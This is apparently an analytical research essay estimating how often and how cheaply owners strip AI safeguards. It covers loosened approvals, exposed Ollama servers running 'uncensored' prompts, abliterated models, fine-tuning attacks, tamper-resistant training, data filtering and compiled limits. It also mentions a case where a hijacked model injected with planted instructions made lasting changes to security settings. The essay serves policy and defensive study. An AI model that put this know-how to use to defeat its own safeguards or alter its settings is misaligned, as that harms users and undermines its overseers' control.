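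*AgentWorm* also identifies fourteen public reports of problems with OpenClaw's approval system, which may help explain why owners drop the controls. One report came from an owner who was spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and loosened them. That is about 83 to 125 hours over 250 working days. At a hypothetical wage of $40 an hour, removing the approvals would be worth about $3,300 to $5,000 a year to this owner. So V, the value of removing a control, can be substantial even for someone who doesn't want to do anything wrong.

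The backups are also relevant to the dispute over whether *Agents of Chaos* tested a normal configuration. OpenClaw's founder objects that the researchers ran the agents with guardrails disabled, without a sandbox and in "sudo mode" (with administrator rights). The founder says the paper has since added a short acknowledgment that guardrails were off, but that headlines about the paper never reflected this.

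The researchers' configuration looks normal on the sandbox and command-line access, since none of the 36 backups had a sandbox or a limit on commands. The founder has a better case on administrator rights and on any guardrails that the researchers switched off, though the post doesn't list them. The founder also has a point about who was using the agents, because OpenClaw's developers had in mind one trusted person per agent, and here twenty researchers were trying to subvert six agents. The experiment can show what goes wrong in such a setup, but not how many owners have a similar one, because the researchers configured the six agents themselves.

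### Machines open to the internet

Researchers can observe some local systems from outside because those systems accept connections from strangers. Ollama, a popular runtime for open-weight models, accepts connections only from its own machine unless the owner changes a setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, searched for machines where someone had changed it. Over 293 days, the scans found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries. More than 48% advertised the ability to call tools. On at least 201, the runtime began each conversation by giving the model a standard "uncensored" system prompt instructing it to disregard its safety limits.

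SentinelLABS calls its count of 201 a lower bound, so the share of owners who remove safeguards is probably higher than 0.11% (201 of 175,108), or about one in 900. The count includes only prompts that a machine disclosed to the scanners and that followed a known template. It misses owners who wrote an original prompt or sent one with each request instead of storing it. It also misses owners who downloaded a model with its refusals already removed, because they needed no special prompt.

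The total of 175,108 machines is just as unsuitable as a denominator. The right one is the number of machines whose system prompts the scanners could read, which SentinelLABS doesn't give. If that number were 10,000, the rate would be 2%. About 36% of the machines appeared in only one observation, and a home computer whose internet address changes may be counted more than once. SentinelLABS describes a persistent core of about 23,000 machines. If all 201 belonged to it, the rate there would be 0.9%, about eight times the rate among all 175,108.

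A scan of this kind also can't detect the wrapper, where the guardrails are. The bookkeeping firm's Ollama server would look the same from outside whether the firm had an approval prompt, a sandbox and a list of permitted recipients, or none of these. For the same reason, the 48% shouldn't be read as the share of machines running agents. A machine that advertises tool use has a model and runtime that can produce a request for a tool, but it may have no software to carry out that request.

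Ollama refuses connections from the internet by default, but all 175,108 machines in the scan accepted them. This is the one protection for which the scan provides a solid count of how many machines lacked it. The share of Ollama installations without it can't be calculated because the total number of installations is missing.

*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI agents, cites public reports of about 500,000 internet-facing OpenClaw installations by late March 2026, of which more than 30,000 had material security risks. An ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine, but many of the ready-made configurations for installing OpenClaw on a server open it to the network. The 500,000 therefore include installations that never had the default as well as those whose owners changed it. A proper study could draw its sample from the reported installations, but the sample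 would be biased because it would leave out every owner who kept the agent off the internet.

### Models with their refusals removed

Removed safeguards are easiest to count when people publish the altered models. Sites such as Hugging Face host thousands of open-weight models that people have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions containing words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories by 9 September 2025, about 0.4% of the over two million models the site then hosted.

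A keyword search misses models that were altered to remove safeguards but aren't labelled that way. It may also have picked up some models that nobody had altered for that purpose, because the search terms included "roleplay". The search also counts the same work repeatedly. A single account held 1,593 of the repositories and, like several other large accounts, seems to specialise in converting existing models into other formats.

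To check whether the modified models behaved as labelled, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of them and to 5 unmodified models. The requests covered topics such as fraud and election disinformation, and most were direct, with no attempt at trickery. Counting partial compliance, the modified models complied with an average of 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. A language model graded the answers, and its judgement of compliance matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

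The 5 unmodified models are not the originals of the 20 modified ones, so these percentages are not a before-and-after comparison. One of the five, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. A different choice of five could have changed the baseline considerably, but it is very unlikely to have closed the gap of 61 percentage points, so the labels are informative. They don't guarantee that safeguards were completely removed, since the modified models still failed to comply with a fifth of the requests.

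Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified uncensored models without depending on labels. They mapped 17,104 language models on Hugging Face, recording which model each came from and which data its makers had used. Starting from 1,218 models they already knew to be uncensored, they trained a program to infer the status of the rest, and it identified 11,598 as uncensored. They tested a random sample of 84 of these and found that all were uncensored.

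But "uncensored" here means only that a model lacks safeguards, whether or not it ever had any. The most downloaded model on the list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with over 19 million downloads, had no safeguards to remove because its developer released it without moderation. Dividing 11,598 by 17,104 also wouldn't give a rate for the whole site, because the group of 17,104 is a small part of it.

The latest figure covers one technique, "abliteration", which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing, without retraining it. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

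| Source | What it counts | Number | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Repositories whose labels suggest removed safeguards | 8,608 (September 2025) | Misses unlabelled models, counts repackaged ones again |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, inferred from their descent | 11,598 (2025) | Includes models that never had safeguards |
| WYSU | Models altered by one technique | Over 6,000 (May 2026) | Leaves out every other technique |

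The three numbers don't form a series, so the fall from 11,598 to 6,000 doesn't indicate a decline. The tenfold rise in abliterated models is real growth in that technique, and it was much faster than the growth of the site as a whole. Some of the rise is probably due to abliteration replacing other methods. According to WYSU, abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods, and Sokhansanj noticed in 2025 that new uncensored models of all kinds were appearing more slowly than before.

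Removing safeguards has also become much cheaper. WYSU quotes the head of Alice, an AI security company, as saying that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do what was a job for a senior data scientist. Alice reported in spring 2026 that a free tool for removing refusals had 17,800 stars and 1,781 forks on GitHub. These figures measure interest in the tool, since a star takes one click and people who study or oppose the tool can fork it too. They don't show how many agent stacks have been stripped of safeguards, a count that is still missing, because the forks are copies of the removal tool.

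Most owners don't need the tool to remove this control, because they can download a model that someone else has already modified. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads of modified models, and five accounts supplied 60.6% of those downloads. One person may download a model many times, so the number of downloads is not the number of users. The total is also only slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

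Little is known about what people do with these models after downloading them, though they seem to run them on machines of their own choosing and not through the large online services. Sokhansanj found that only 1 of the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many hosted models, was uncensored. Lin and colleagues found uncensored models in 52 of 188 web applications listed in directories of AI tools, and in another 229 open-source applications on GitHub. Most of the GitHub applications offered uncensored chat, so few are likely to be agents that can send email or run commands. Still, the 229 are the closest anyone has come to counting open-source software built around a model without refusals. The share of open-source AI applications they represent is unknown, because no one knows how many Lin and colleagues would have found by searching for every kind of model.

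### How to measure a true rate

A study could estimate r by following new installations of one agent stack. The developer would invite, say, every fiftieth visitor to the download page to take part, before they change anything. Researchers would check each installation on the first day, after one month and after three months. They would then know what population they had sampled, and everyone in the denominator would have started with the guardrail.

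The check should test the running system. Researchers could have the agent attempt a harmless action that the guardrail should block, such as writing to a forbidden folder or emailing a dummy address outside the permitted list. This would detect a guardrail that is still in the settings but no longer works, which a count of files would miss. The researchers should also record whether the owner switched the guardrail off, deleted it from the code, or replaced it with something else. A firm that turns off approval prompts after installing a good automated check has not become less safe, but the Claude Code figures can't be used to tell it apart from a firm that has become less safe.

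If the true rate is around 5%, a sample of about 1,800 installations is enough to estimate it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Refusals to take part are a much bigger problem, because a larger sample doesn't reduce the uncertainty they cause. Suppose 60% of those invited agree, and 5% of them have removed the guardrail, which is 3% of everyone invited. The other 40% might all have removed it or all have kept it, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 43%.

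Owners who won't allow an inspection might answer a question, if the answer can't incriminate them. In a method called randomised response, each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads regardless of the truth, and answers honestly on tails. A "yes" then proves nothing about the person who gave it. If P is the share of "yes" answers and everyone follows the instructions,

P = 1/2 + r/2, so r = 2P − 1.

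If 54% answer "yes", the estimated rate is 8%. Protecting respondents' privacy makes this estimate less precise. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if the same people had answered a direct question truthfully.

Researchers would need to survey forks separately, and they couldn't include private copies. They could list every public fork of OpenClaw and run the original project's guardrail tests on each, using the tests from the version it was forked from so that forks of older versions aren't mistaken for ones with guardrails removed. Download counts, where a site records them, would show which forks are used most.

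These methods would catch few hostile owners, who would decline to take part or lie. Evidence about them has to come from investigations of incidents. Suppose investigators found that 40% of the installations behind serious incidents were missing a guardrail, against 5% of installations in general. The odds of a missing guardrail would then be nearly 13 times as high among the installations behind serious incidents ((0.4/0.6) ÷ (0.05/0.95) ≈ 12.7). Part of that difference would reflect the kind of owner who removes a guardrail rather than the effect of removing it.

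## Limits trained into the model

The bookkeeping firm can delete a filter in minutes because the filter is a separate program. A limit that OpenAI trained into gpt-oss-120b exists only in the model's weights, so an owner who wants to remove it has to change the weights.

Developers train limits into a model in three ways. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves its knowledge in place. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard survive later changes to the weights. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it.

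Researchers usually express the durability of these limits in steps or tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text. Both convert into C, the cost of removal in the deterrence condition C + pL > V:

C = (processor-hours × hourly rent) + cost of training data + wages.

Steps and tokens determine only the first term, which can be very small even when the number of steps sounds large.

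### Refusal training

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of example conversations, including some in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. The developer may also have the model produce several replies to the same request and reward the better ones. Each round of training changes the weights slightly, making the model more likely to refuse similar requests.

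The owner receives one set of weights containing both the dangerous knowledge and the tendency to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. Fine-tuning usually adds a thin layer of behaviour, and a little more of it can bring a hidden capability back.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily tampering removes a model's refusals. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It applied nine kinds of tampering to each model and searched 40 configurations of each kind for the most damaging. It then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. A configuration counted only if the model kept at least 90%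 of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

That last condition excludes attacks that ruin the model's general capabilities. Without it, one configuration raised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score but cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. An owner who used this configuration would have a model that agreed to every request but was too damaged to carry out most of them.

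Even with the condition, the worst attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Choosing the worst of many attempts inflates these figures a little, since some attempts score well by luck. But the average over all kinds of malicious tampering was 0.82 to 0.85 for the same models, so an owner wouldn't need to find the most effective one. Size gave no protection in the two larger models that Hossain and colleagues tried. Under one kind of retraining, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the version with 8 billion parameters.

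A high score is good evidence that the refusals are gone, but it doesn't prove that the answers would work. Someone who asked for a dangerous recipe might get one that is detailed and confidently worded but wrong.

Two of the nine kinds of tampering used only harmless data, and these also raised the scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average after harmless fine-tuning was 0.35. The bookkeeping firm risks accidentally weakening its agent's limits in the same way when it trains the agent on local tax forms.

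### What it cost to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3

The models in that benchmark are small. The best figures for a leading model come from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of the Z.ai model. In simulated tests, the researchers got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique.

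*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that a model whose weights Anthropic had altered complied in all 50 runs, a result compatible with a true compliance rate as low as about 94%. The altered model refused 2% to 12% of a set of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90% for the original, and did no worse than the original on science questions.

Anthropic used about 2,200 processor-hours for this, which cost roughly $4,400. It estimated that a team with previous experience would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Both figures cover only processor rental, at $2 an hour. A week of a specialist's time could easily cost more than the processors, so $1,200 is too low an estimate of C for an owner who starts from nothing and has to hire someone.

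Most other owners can avoid the cost of removing the limits by downloading a version that someone else has modified. According to Vonk, such versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release. Owners still need data-centre hardware to run one. Renting eight processors at $2 an hour each would cost $1,200 for 75 hours, as much as an experienced team would spend on the whole removal.

On a server that nobody inspects, refusal training restrains an owner only if the cost of removing it (C) alone exceeds what removal is worth to that owner (V). Removal costs $1,200, so the training restrains only owners who value removal at less than that. The modified copies lower this threshold further.

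Anthropic sells hosted models and competes with Z.ai, as Vonk points out, so its comparisons need some care. Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. But only one of the three techniques allowed a like-for-like comparison, because the other two require access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. Most of Claude's advantage could therefore come from the weights staying on Anthropic's servers rather than from better refusal training. The removal cost is less open to this objection, since it is the cost of work that Anthropic did and that any well-equipped laboratory could repeat.

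Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that Z.ai would use the roughly two weeks before publishing the weights to strengthen the safeguards. Removing them still cost no more than a few thousand dollars.

The previous version, GLM-5.2, may have had fewer limits to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, so C was zero for those tasks. (Dual-use knowledge has both peaceful and harmful applications.) *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates the model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed. The two evaluations may disagree because they used different tests.

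### Training a model to withstand retraining

In 2024 several research groups published methods for making safeguards survive changes to the weights. One of the first was TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues. During training, the developer repeatedly copies the model, retrains the copy as an attacker would, and measures how much harmful behaviour has come back. The developer then adjusts the original so that the next simulated attack achieves less. In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

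average over attacks A of H(A(θ)) + λ · G(θ).

A(θ) stands for the weights after attack A, H for the harm the attacked model can do, and G for the model's errors on ordinary tasks before the attack. The developer uses λ to set how much ordinary performance counts in training. If λ is too small, training can reduce harm simply by making the model less capable overall.

In circuit breaking, another method from 2024, the developer trains the model so that harmful requests produce internal activity unrelated to what they produced before. This disrupts the model's processing of those requests, while harmless requests produce the same activity as before. An owner who receives either kind of model should be able to use and fine-tune it normally, but retraining it for harmful purposes should take a long time or ruin it.

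Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers later attacked the same kinds of defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. One likely reason is that each method trains the model against a narrow class of attacks, and an owner can use a different one.

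Several hundred training steps cost almost nothing. O'Brien and colleagues ran about 10,000 steps on a model with 6.9 billion parameters in 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours. At that pace, 300 steps take about one processor-hour, which costs $2 at the rental rate Anthropic paid. Each step would cost more on a larger model, but a defence that raised the cost tenfold would still leave C far below any V worth worrying about.

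Hossain and colleagues included TAR in their benchmark, using weights released by its inventors. TAR reduced the worst-case harmfulness score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few owners would choose this model, and those who wanted a capable model without safeguards would start from the undefended one.

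They also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models each. With four of the defences, the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, but the harmfulness scores were still 0.70 or higher. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

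The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for this case, it lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned defence left the score at 0.82 or above.

A careless owner might do something like the weak attack by fine-tuning a model on a few thousand old customer emails without noticing that they include some bad examples. A defence like Booster could preserve most of the model's refusals in that case, but its results vary too much between models for a developer to rely on it. Still, preventing accidental damage seems a more realistic goal for these methods than preventing deliberate removal.

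### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering takes place before training. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training several models from scratch, identical except for their training text and the safeguards added afterwards. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers wanted to produce models without knowledge of certain biology topics related to biological weapons. They used these topics as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, which they had good reason not to handle.

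The filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist. Documents with at least two of these terms go to a classifier, which estimates from the full text whether they belong to the unwanted topics. More than 90% of documents skip the classifier, which reduces the computation needed. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model.

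The strictest version dropped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged. These made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase, and many were harmless. In the last phase, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents, while the classifier, when used, removed only 4.96%. Even so, filtering caused no visible loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

The models' ignorance was hard to measure because some questions in the standard test, WMDP-Bio, can be answered without knowing the subject. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets 25% right, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. In a second test, of 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so that it couldn't compare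 the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test.

A filtered model never learned the missing topics, so an owner who wants it to know them has to train it on them. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with about 305 million tokens of scientific text on those topics. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) judge that careful selection of training data is the hardest of the current safeguards to remove from a published model.

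Filtering also held up under retraining that wasn't meant to undo it. The researchers retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as an owner might retrain one on company documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the unwanted topics stayed the same.

The 10,000 steps are less impressive in money terms, since they took 34 processor-hours, which cost $68 at $2 an hour. Because the attack didn't restore the knowledge, $68 is only a lower limit on the computing part of C, but an owner who can afford that can probably afford ten times as much. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the skill to run several thousand more.

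O'Brien and colleagues expect the larger obstacle to be the second term in C, the training data. They used 24,453 documents that other researchers had already collected. Creating all the WMDP datasets and tests, including the biology part, cost more than $200,000. A malicious owner wouldn't need all of that, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that suitable data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require significant help from experts. If they are right, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing. But nobody has measured how data quality affects the result, and a cheap, badly chosen collection might do nearly as well.

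An owner without expertise also cannot always tell whether the retraining worked. They can see within a minute that a model no longer refuses requests, but only a virologist could tell whether it has relearned virology correctly.

### When the prompt supplies what the model lacks

A model that never learned a fact in training can still use it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and tested models trained on filtered data with and without the relevant summary. The models answered well when given the summary.

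How much this matters depends on where the text comes from. If the owner has to find the right paper and paste it in, the model adds little, because the owner could have read the paper. An agent with a search tool can find it unaided. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without a model. That is true for a single fact in a single paper, but less convincing for a task that requires combining fifty papers and noticing which ones are wrong. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model ignorant of a subject may also be worse at searching it. They knew of no direct test of this in large models, and without one the size of the gap in filtering's protection is unknown.

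In the original experiment, models that combined circuit breaking with the other safeguard resisted answering even when given the summary. They also withstood some other attacks better than models with either safeguard alone. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Combining the safeguards therefore hinders someone who only uses the model much more than an owner who is willing to retrain it.

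The researchers also tried rewriting the biology documents to contain false information and mixing them into the training text. They expected misinformed models to be harder to correct than ignorant ones. The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on them often raised the models' scores on the unwanted topics. The researchers suspect that even false text that resembled biology helped the models guess.

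### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

The main counterexample is gpt-oss, the bookkeeping firm's own model. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues (2025) found a form of data filtering ineffective on it. Casper and colleagues add that developers rarely publish how much data they filtered or how much computing they used to do it, which makes this result hard to compare with the success on the smaller models.

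Scale is one possible explanation. If 0.2% of training text is dangerous and a filter catches 99% of it, about 11 million dangerous tokens remain in a training set of 550 billion, and 200 million remain in one of 10 trillion. The larger figure approaches the amount that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attempt at retraining. A larger model may also learn more from each document, or work out missing facts from permitted ones. Casper and colleagues list both possibilities as open problems. The filter may also have been worse or narrower. The two results are a reason to test each filtered model by trying to retrain it, as Wallace and colleagues did before the release of gpt-oss. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

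According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works better for entire fields of science or engineering than for niche topics within them. This makes sense if a model can piece together a narrow topic from related ones. But broader filtering also removes more knowledge that honest owners need. A hospital laboratory, for example, would have little use for a model that knows no virology.

Filtering also works poorly on behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Two groups removed toxic and harmful text from the training data, then gave the models ordinary safety training. The resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, while insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no particular fact. A model may even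 need examples of harmful requests to learn to refuse them.

Filtering is less clearly suited to hacking. Writing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software) requires specialised knowledge that a filter might remove, but a defender needs most of the same knowledge to find the flaw, judge how serious it is and check that the repair works. Fasano and colleagues say that selected defenders used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build exploits on its own, to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A filter that removed this ability from an open-weight model would take it from defenders too.

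Much of a model's hacking skill may come from hacking practice and general coding training rather than from documents. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on hacking tasks in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the skill as partly a by-product: Z.ai wanted a better coding agent and got one that was also very good at discovering exploits. A developer can leave out the hacking practice, but leaving out everything that makes a model good at reading code, finding errors and trying again until a program runs would mean giving up the coding agent. Nobody has published an experiment on hacking comparable to the one on biology, so filtering may work better here than this reasoning suggests, but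 there is no evidence yet that it does.

The fraudulent email to 340 customers is the extreme case, because it requires only a polite paragraph and a bank account number. Filtering out the knowledge needed to write it would make the model useless for office work.

### Whether enough retraining undoes any safeguard

Casper and colleagues state as a general rule that an owner can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. They conclude that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

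The rule must hold for an owner with unlimited data and computing power, who could continue training until the new training outweighed the old, or train another model from scratch. The evidence supports a much stronger claim for refusal training, since all 21 models in the benchmark lost their refusals and kept most of their abilities, and Anthropic removed a leading model's refusals for a few thousand dollars. Nobody has shown how much training it would take to undo data filtering. The best-known experiment stopped at 10,000 steps with the safeguard still largely in place, unless the researchers also supplied the missing text.

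C cannot exceed the cost of training a replacement from scratch. The filtered models were trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. At the attack's pace, that would take roughly 61,000 processor-hours, or about $120,000 at $2 an hour, plus the cost of obtaining the text. The limit would be far higher for a leading model. A safeguard with C between the attack's $68 and $120,000 could stop a lone amateur but not a company.

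An owner seldom needs to retrain a filtered model, because another developer has usually released a comparable model without the filter. The filtered research models were weaker than other open-weight models of their size, so a malicious owner had no reason to retrain them. A filter can restrict owners only if every open-weight model good enough for their purpose has one, so a single developer who releases such a model without a filter can make the other developers' filters ineffective.

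Trained limits are more likely to survive when the owner isn't trying to remove them. A model trained on filtered data still lacks the filtered knowledge after ordinary fine-tuning, so the bookkeeping firm can teach it tax forms without adding knowledge the firm never wanted it to have. Refusals are easy to remove, but they can still stop an agent from following an instruction in a malicious invoice if the instruction looks plainly harmful.

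A more durable limit mainly delays hostile owners, because a retrained model is as easy to publish and copy as one with its refusals removed. If restoring a subject that was filtered out of the training data costs $50,000 in data and expert help, most individual owners will never pay it, but one well-funded group might for its own reasons.

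## Limits compiled into the software

A developer who can't make a limit last in the weights can build it into the program that runs them. OpenClaw's guardrails are mostly settings, which can usually be turned off, but a rule in the program itself can be written without an off setting. A compiler translates the program's source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. To remove the rule, someone has to change the source code and compile it again, or alter the binary, which is much harder to read than source code.

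### Four ways to build in a limit

The simplest compiled limit is a hard-coded check. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's wrapper blocks any email to more than 50 recipients. An employee with a text editor can change that number to 5,000 if it is in a settings file, but needs a programmer to change it if it is in the binary.

A compiler can help enforce such a check. *Can Rust Make Unsafe AI Agent Actions Unrepresentable?*, a blog post about the programming language Rust, gives proposed and approved actions different types, and the function that carries out an action accepts only the approved type. If the firm's wrapper worked this way, code that sent an unapproved email wouldn't compile. This helps when a new programmer doesn't know the rule, but a programmer who wants to remove the rule can still rewrite the function.

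Code signing protects a program against alteration. The developer computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the program and signs it with a private key. Before the program starts, a checker computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. Changing a single byte gives a different hash, so the altered program doesn't start. The developer can also sign the filter and the model file separately and have the main program reject any part without a valid signature.

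The signature lets the owner verify that the program came from its author unaltered, but the author can't use it to verify what the owner is running. The checker is on the owner's machine, either as part of the program, which the owner can alter, or as part of the operating system, which the owner administers. Code signing therefore protects well against someone tampering with a download on its way to the owner, but does little to stop the owner from altering the program.

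A developer can also encrypt the weights and put the key in the one program that is supposed to use them. Copying the weights file is then useless without the key. But the program has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so the key and the readable weights are both in the machine's memory while the model runs, and the owner controls the operating system that manages that memory. (Keeping the key in protected hardware changes this.)

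Obfuscation is an attempt to close that gap in software. It rewrites a program so that it works as before but nobody can understand or separate its parts.

### Separating the model from the policy

All four techniques protect some version of the same guarded program, G:

G(x) = model(x) if policy(x) allows the request x, and a refusal otherwise.

The limit works only if the owner can't run model(x) on its own. An owner with the source code can compile a version without the policy, and an owner with a separate copy of the weights can bypass G by loading them in any ordinary runtime.

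For such a limit C, the cost of removal, is the cost of the cheapest route:

C = min(cost of altering G, cost of getting the weights elsewhere, cost of switching to another model).

Suppose a developer spends a year hardening the program that enforces the limits and raises the cost of altering it from $500 to $50,000. If the model inside is gpt-oss-120b, the owner can download the weights from a public site for perhaps $50 of an employee's time and run them without the program, so getting around the limits still costs about $50. No technique for protecting the program can help, including perfect obfuscation, because the owner doesn't need to attack it.

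A compiled limit can bind an owner only if the developer has never published the weights and the model is clearly better than the free alternatives. Even then, one owner can weaken the limit for everyone by extracting the weights and posting them online.

### Agent software with fixed limits

Several agent products of 2026 advertise limits that nobody can switch off. OpenParallax's *Non-Negotiable Defenses* lists ten mechanisms hard-coded into the compiled binary. One is a pipeline that evaluates the agent's actions in up to four stages: a fixed policy, a quick automated check, a language model and a person. Another blocks access to sensitive locations, such as the folder where a computer keeps its login keys. A third hashes each action when the agent proposes it and again just before it runs, so that nobody can substitute a different action in between. The project also keeps a list of 14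 settings that must never become changeable through the configuration command, such as the one that would disable the audit log. An automated test enforces the list in case a contributor forgets it.

OpenParallax states that an owner can disable any of these mechanisms by modifying the source code and recompiling it. This is probably a small job for a programmer, and a coding agent could do much of it. An owner who can't program, such as a bookkeeper, could wait for someone else's modified build. The model is also separate from the program, so the owner could run it in a different wrapper.

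An owner can weaken some of the defences without recompiling anything. The pipeline always runs, but the owner chooses between default, strict and permissive policies and picks the language model that judges the actions. The check on where sensitive data may flow is also always active, but it has an "audit" mode as well as an "enforce" mode, and the audit mode presumably records violations without blocking them. The sandbox is listed as a fixed mechanism, but the agent starts without it if the operating system doesn't support it. According to OpenParallax's *Structural Isolation*, the sandbox on Windows stops the agent from starting other programs but doesn't restrict file or network access.

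Hard-coding is much more useful against the agent. OpenParallax leaves out the off switch because an attacker could use it, for example by planting an instruction that looks like a message from the user. A flaw of this kind in OpenClaw let a hijacked model make lasting changes to security settings. If there is no setting to change, the agent would have to rebuild and replace the program, which a sandbox can prevent. A careless owner who is tired of approval prompts also has no single switch to turn them off, although the permissive policy is close to one.

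Other developers explicitly make the narrower claim that an agent can't change its own limits. NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) describes NemoClaw, a system that locks file restrictions when it creates the sandbox and keeps OpenClaw's settings in a folder the agent can't change. NVIDIA promises that even a hijacked agent can't relax its own policy, but makes no such promise about the person who creates the sandbox. Hevolve's *guardrails audit* describes a hard-coded list of five files that coding agents may not modify, including the file that contains the list. The software checks each change a coding agent submits against the list, but the owner can change the list in a text editor.

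*The Guardians* (2026), an essay on agent security, quotes a preprint in which Joel Fokou calls for an "independent, immutable validator" between the part of a system that reasons and the part that acts. Such a validator can reasonably be called immutable from the agent's side, but an owner who controls the machine can still change it.

### What obfuscation can guarantee

If the weights exist only inside G, whether the limits hold depends on whether the owner can take G apart. The strongest goal for an obfuscator is a virtual black box. *On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (2008) loosely defines this to mean that whatever someone can do with the obfuscated program, they could also do by giving inputs to the original program and reading its outputs. An owner with such a version of G would learn no more from it than a customer learns from using a hosted model.

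In 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof starts with two long random strings, a and b, and two programs. Program C returns b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b.

Someone who can only try inputs on C cannot in practice tell it from a program that always returns 0, because guessing a 128-bit string takes about 2^127 attempts on average. But someone who holds working code for C, however scrambled, can give the code to D, and D will return 1. With further work, Barak and colleagues combined C and D into one program that no obfuscator can turn into a black box. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) extends the result to obfuscated programs in the form of quantum states.

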